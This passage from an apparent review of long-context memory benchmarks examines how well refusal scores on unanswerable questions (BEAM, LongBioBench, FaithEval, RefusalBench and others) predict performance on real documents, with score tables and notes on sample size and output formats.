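*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark that scores refusals separately. It contains 100 artificial conversations, each between about 100,000 and 10 million tokens long. Each conversation has two unanswerable questions and two questions about stated facts, and the table compares scores on these two types of question. In the "with search" columns, the model received only the five exchanges most similar to the question rather than the whole conversation. The judge could award half marks.

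| Model | Refusals, 100K | Refusals, 1M | Refusals, 1M with search | Facts, 100K | Facts, 1M | Facts, 1M with search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.0% | 34.2% | 65.0% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 40.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.2% | 51.0% | 48.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% | 64.2% | 75.0% | 33.3% | 37.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.5% | 49.2% | 77.8% | 27.3% | 15.3% | 39.9% |

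Llama 4 Maverick was the best at recalling facts from the full conversation and the worst at refusing unanswerable questions. With search, it refused far more of these questions and recalled slightly fewer facts. The search may have helped by removing distractors, but it may also have made the model more cautious in general. BEAM does not report how often the model refused answerable questions, which would help distinguish these explanations.

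Tavakoli and colleagues tested ten abilities and found that every method did best on refusals. However, a model may refuse often simply because it can't find much. In the longest conversations, of 10 million tokens, Gemini scored 75.0% on refusals and 7.5% on facts. None of the models could take in that much text, so each received only the most recent part that fitted. Many of Gemini's refusals may have been accurate for the part it received, but they do not show that it could search the whole conversation.

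*MemStrata* reports a more recent BEAM result, in which its system scored 57.5% on 30 unanswerable questions about conversations of around a million tokens, compared with 53.3% for a simpler search method. With so few questions, the margin of error on each score could be as much as 18 points, so the results can't show which is better.

Developers also use BEAM in their own reports. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), published in October, includes the 128K version among its tests of long-context memory and gives the model the whole conversation. But refusal is only one of the ten abilities BEAM tests, so if a developer reports a single average over all ten, a 50-point fall on refusals lowers it by only 5 points.

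### Outdated facts and compulsory answers

In a long conversation, a fact can be correct when the user mentions it and wrong later. LongBioBench has no gaps of this kind. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with 74 questions about facts that had changed. The prompt encouraged the model to reply "unknown" when unsure.

| Facts given to the model | Current answer | Outdated answer | "Unknown" | Other |
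|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current fact | 28 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Current fact and three unrelated facts | 39 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Outdated and current facts | 11 | 16 | 45 | 2 |
| Outdated and current facts and two unrelated facts | 9 | 27 | 38 | 0 |

The model refused 46 of the questions even when it had only the current fact to read, so a failed search can't explain these false refusals. When it also received the outdated fact, it refused about as often but gave far fewer correct answers, mainly because it gave outdated ones instead. Adding unrelated facts reduced refusals with or without the outdated fact, much as longer records did in ClinTraceBench. This was an exploratory run with an early prompt and is not the study's main evidence.

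*Reclaim Evaluation* (June 2026) found that a system's output format can prevent a model from refusing. When frontier models had an unreliable memory containing an outdated value, they declined to give that value if they could reply in ordinary text. When the format required them to fill in an answer field, they gave the outdated value 72% to 100% of the time. They never gave it when the memory was blank, but then there was no outdated value to copy.

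Therefore, a high refusal score from LongBioBench may not apply to software that requires an answer every time. Evaluators testing a model for such software should use the software's output format and, if possible, add a way to report that the answer is missing.

A more accurate memory system may also be no better at indicating when it lacks an answer. In *Ground Truth First* (July 2026), the most accurate system gave a specific wrong answer in 93.9% of its errors, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate. The most accurate system still made up the fewest answers overall because it made fewer errors, but users would get almost no warning when it was wrong.

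### How well biographies predict real documents

The main evidence that LongBioBench predicts performance on realistic tasks is its correlation with HELMET, a long-context benchmark built from such tasks. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.853 across the 12 models with scores on both at 128K. Because there are so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.55 to 0.96.

The correlation is between overall scores, and IDK is only one of LongBioBench's 15 tasks, so the correlation could be just as high if IDK scores were unrelated to how models handle missing answers in real documents. Some of the correlation probably also comes from models that can barely use 128K tokens and so score badly on any test of that length.

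Refusal accuracy (R) can vary widely even between tests that both use realistic passages. In FaithEval, the best score on the original passages was 80.1%, and every model scored at least 13.6 points lower on the rewritten ones, so GPT-4o's R was at most 66.5%. On the Wikipedia questions in RefusalBench, it was about 96%. The RefusalBench prompt offers a choice of refusal codes, which may have encouraged GPT-4o to refuse, and the two studies may have used different versions of the model. But given a gap of almost 30 points between these tests, a score on biographies is unlikely to predict R closely for leases or medical records.

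A low joint accuracy on biographies is still a useful warning, especially with short texts. If a model invents P1's hobby when there are only 15 biographies to read, it will probably also invent answers when the missing information is harder to notice. A low score at 128K is harder to apply to a ten-page lease, since the model may have failed only because of the length.

A high score is weaker evidence because it shows only that a model can find a plainly worded fact, and can refuse when that fact is missing, at the length tested. Setiawan's small models refused almost every question whose answer was missing, but passages supporting a wrong answer misled them on many of the same questions. LongSeal also suggests that a model may find far fewer answers in web pages, which would lower its joint accuracy even if it refused just as well.

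An evaluator could measure the relation directly by running the same models on LongBioBench and on pairs made from real documents, with the same lengths, instruction and grading, and then correlating A, R and J separately between the two. None of the tests in this section makes this comparison. FaithEval and Setiawan's test have answerable and unanswerable versions of each question but use short texts. LongMemEval and BEAM use long conversations but do not score matched pairs. Adding a version of LongSeal without the helpful document could fill this gap.
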